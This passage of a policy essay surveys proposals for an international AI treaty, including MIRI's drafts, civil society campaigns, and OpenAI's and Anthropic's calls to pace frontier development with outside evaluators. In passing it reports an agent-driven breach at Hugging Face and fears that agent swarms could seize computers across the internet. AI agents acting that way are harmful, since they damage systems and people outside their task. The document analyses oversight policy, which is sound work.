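The suggested obligations also need a lawyer's attention. One would forbid states from allowing AI that poses an unacceptable risk unless "the international community" has authorised it. A treaty would have to specify which body gives that permission and by what vote. On verification, states would only promise to cooperate fully with whatever checks the international community required.

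The structure also creates a political problem, because states could sign the protocol on safety and ignore the one on sharing benefits, or the reverse. A sponsor would have to link the two.

| Point | MIRI's US–China version | MIRI's 15-seat version | Canadian outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | As many states as possible, with council seats for the five permanent members | A core group at first, eventually every state |
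| Who pays | The council's members | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Not settled |
| How a state leaves | With 12 months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters | The same | Not settled |
| Government sponsor | None known | None known | None known |

Singapore's foreign minister came closest to the Canadian proposal in September 2026, when he named a UN framework convention as one option for AI safeguards, but he did not submit a text. Singapore or another state could write one by combining the outline's structure with MIRI's rules on chips and whistleblowers and leaving out MIRI's ban on research.

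### Campaigns for a mandate

Other civil society groups ask governments to negotiate but leave the wording to the governments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the best-known example. CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

The appeal set a deadline for a mandate, but its organisers left governments to choose both the forum and the limits. This made the appeal easy to sign, because people who wanted to ban different things could all support it. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included an OpenAI co-founder, a Google DeepMind researcher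 and Anthropic's head of information security, though their signatures did not commit the companies. The appeal contained no draft text that a supportive government could put to a vote.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, issued the declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* in March 2026 with eleven scientists, officials and other experts. It asks states to regulate AI urgently and to hold "a more inclusive global dialogue", in which the UN would have an essential role, but it does not ask for a treaty. Its three priorities are peace and security, human rights, and the environment, so a mandate based on it would cover autonomous weapons, surveillance and the electricity that data centres use, which is too much for one negotiation on frontier AI. But a drafter could use contacts such as the signatories Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology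 envoy, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

Campaigners can do a lot once a government agrees to lead, as they did for the landmine ban. They have less effect on a forum where opponents hold a veto. In September 2026, the Elders, the Future of Life Institute and six governments sponsored a meeting in New York. Ministers there asked for talks on an autonomous weapons treaty to start in November, but states did not start them.

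Some campaigners don't want to wait for a treaty. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), told every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar from its market any that fail basic safety requirements. Governments can do all of this under their own laws, and if several chose the same requirements, a treaty drafter could later copy them.

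### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week earlier Anthropic had said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible. Both companies had noticed that AI was doing more of the work of building new AI systems. Neither statement settled who would belong to such an organisation or how it would decide to slow development.

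Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay on AI policy that month. Alongside it, the company released a framework for regulating frontier AI and called for binding audits, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Internationally, Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate their rules, share advanced chips and restrict their adversaries' access. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that this is a closed group of states, while an AI-designed disease or an uncontrolled system would harm members and outsiders alike.

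In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was alarmed by how quickly AI was speeding up its own development, and by the Hugging Face breach. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

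1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

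Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step would need government help, partly because competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported Amodei but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

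Later that month, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman briefed the Security Council. According to Xinhua, Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. Amodei asked for common tests, ways to verify commitments, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

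These requests would fit easily into a list of treaty chapters, but the details would need work. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method. It has no inspectors, so a new agreement would add something only if it put duties on AI developers or let outsiders check them. Amodei also asked for governments to be notified of incidents "significant to global security". He acknowledged in his essay that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so a developer could argue that it was not such an incident.

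Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, made a more specific suggestion, that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did in an incident. Hugging Face had been the victim of a breach, so he had good reason to want those records. His company also makes its money from open AI and would gain from the wider use of open-source tools, which he recommended at the same meeting.

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined AI legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thought a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI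 and can shape the rules for it. Chinese officials would have little reason to negotiate from a text by a company with these views.

### Whether developers should write the rules

The first argument for letting developers draft text is that they know how their agents behave during training, what their logs record and which safeguards fail. A diplomat who guessed at these things could write a reporting duty that no company could meet, or one that missed the most dangerous incidents. Companies are also more likely to obey rules they consider workable. Some of their proposals would burden the companies themselves, such as letting outsiders watch their staff at work, which few businesses volunteer to do.

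Critics reply that developers would be writing their own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when it asked everyone to slow down. A limit on the rate of progress would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His concern may be entirely sincere, but a competitor in Paris or Beijing would still check every clause of a draft for terms that favor Anthropic.

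In trade law, governments have already adopted much of a text written by companies. In 1988 a committee of large American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, joined European and Japanese business groups in publishing a detailed proposal for global rules on patents and copyright. American negotiators took up many of its ideas, and the 1994 agreement on intellectual property contained most of what the companies wanted. The companies understood the subject better than almost anyone, but poorer countries soon found that the patent rules made medicines more expensive. In 2001 those countries had to win a declaration confirming their right to protect public health.

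Governments used industry's knowledge differently under the ozone treaty. Engineers from companies that made or used ozone-destroying chemicals sat on expert panels, which told governments where substitutes existed and how soon factories could switch. The governments then set the limits. This is a better model for AI because it lets developers supply facts and object to unworkable wording without choosing the thresholds.

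The division works only if developers tell governments what they know, and a company's public reports may leave out what matters most. Anthropic, for example, published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report. A company can have a good reason for redactions, since publishing a faster way to do AI research would spread it. But a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference.

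Anyone drafting Amodei's speed limit would need to know how much AI is speeding up its own development, and AI companies hold most of the evidence. Embedded evaluators could compare a company's public reports with its internal records. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, but the arrangement is voluntary and depends on the company's goodwill.

A treaty could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to admit evaluators and by giving someone other than the company the final decision on redactions. MIRI's drafts would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and a drafter could extend that protection to evaluators' findings. The unredacted report could go to the treaty's secretariat, which would publish a summary. But the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese staff at the secretariat read an American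 company's research methods, so each developer's home government might have to keep the full copy. The other parties would then depend on that government's honesty instead of the company's.
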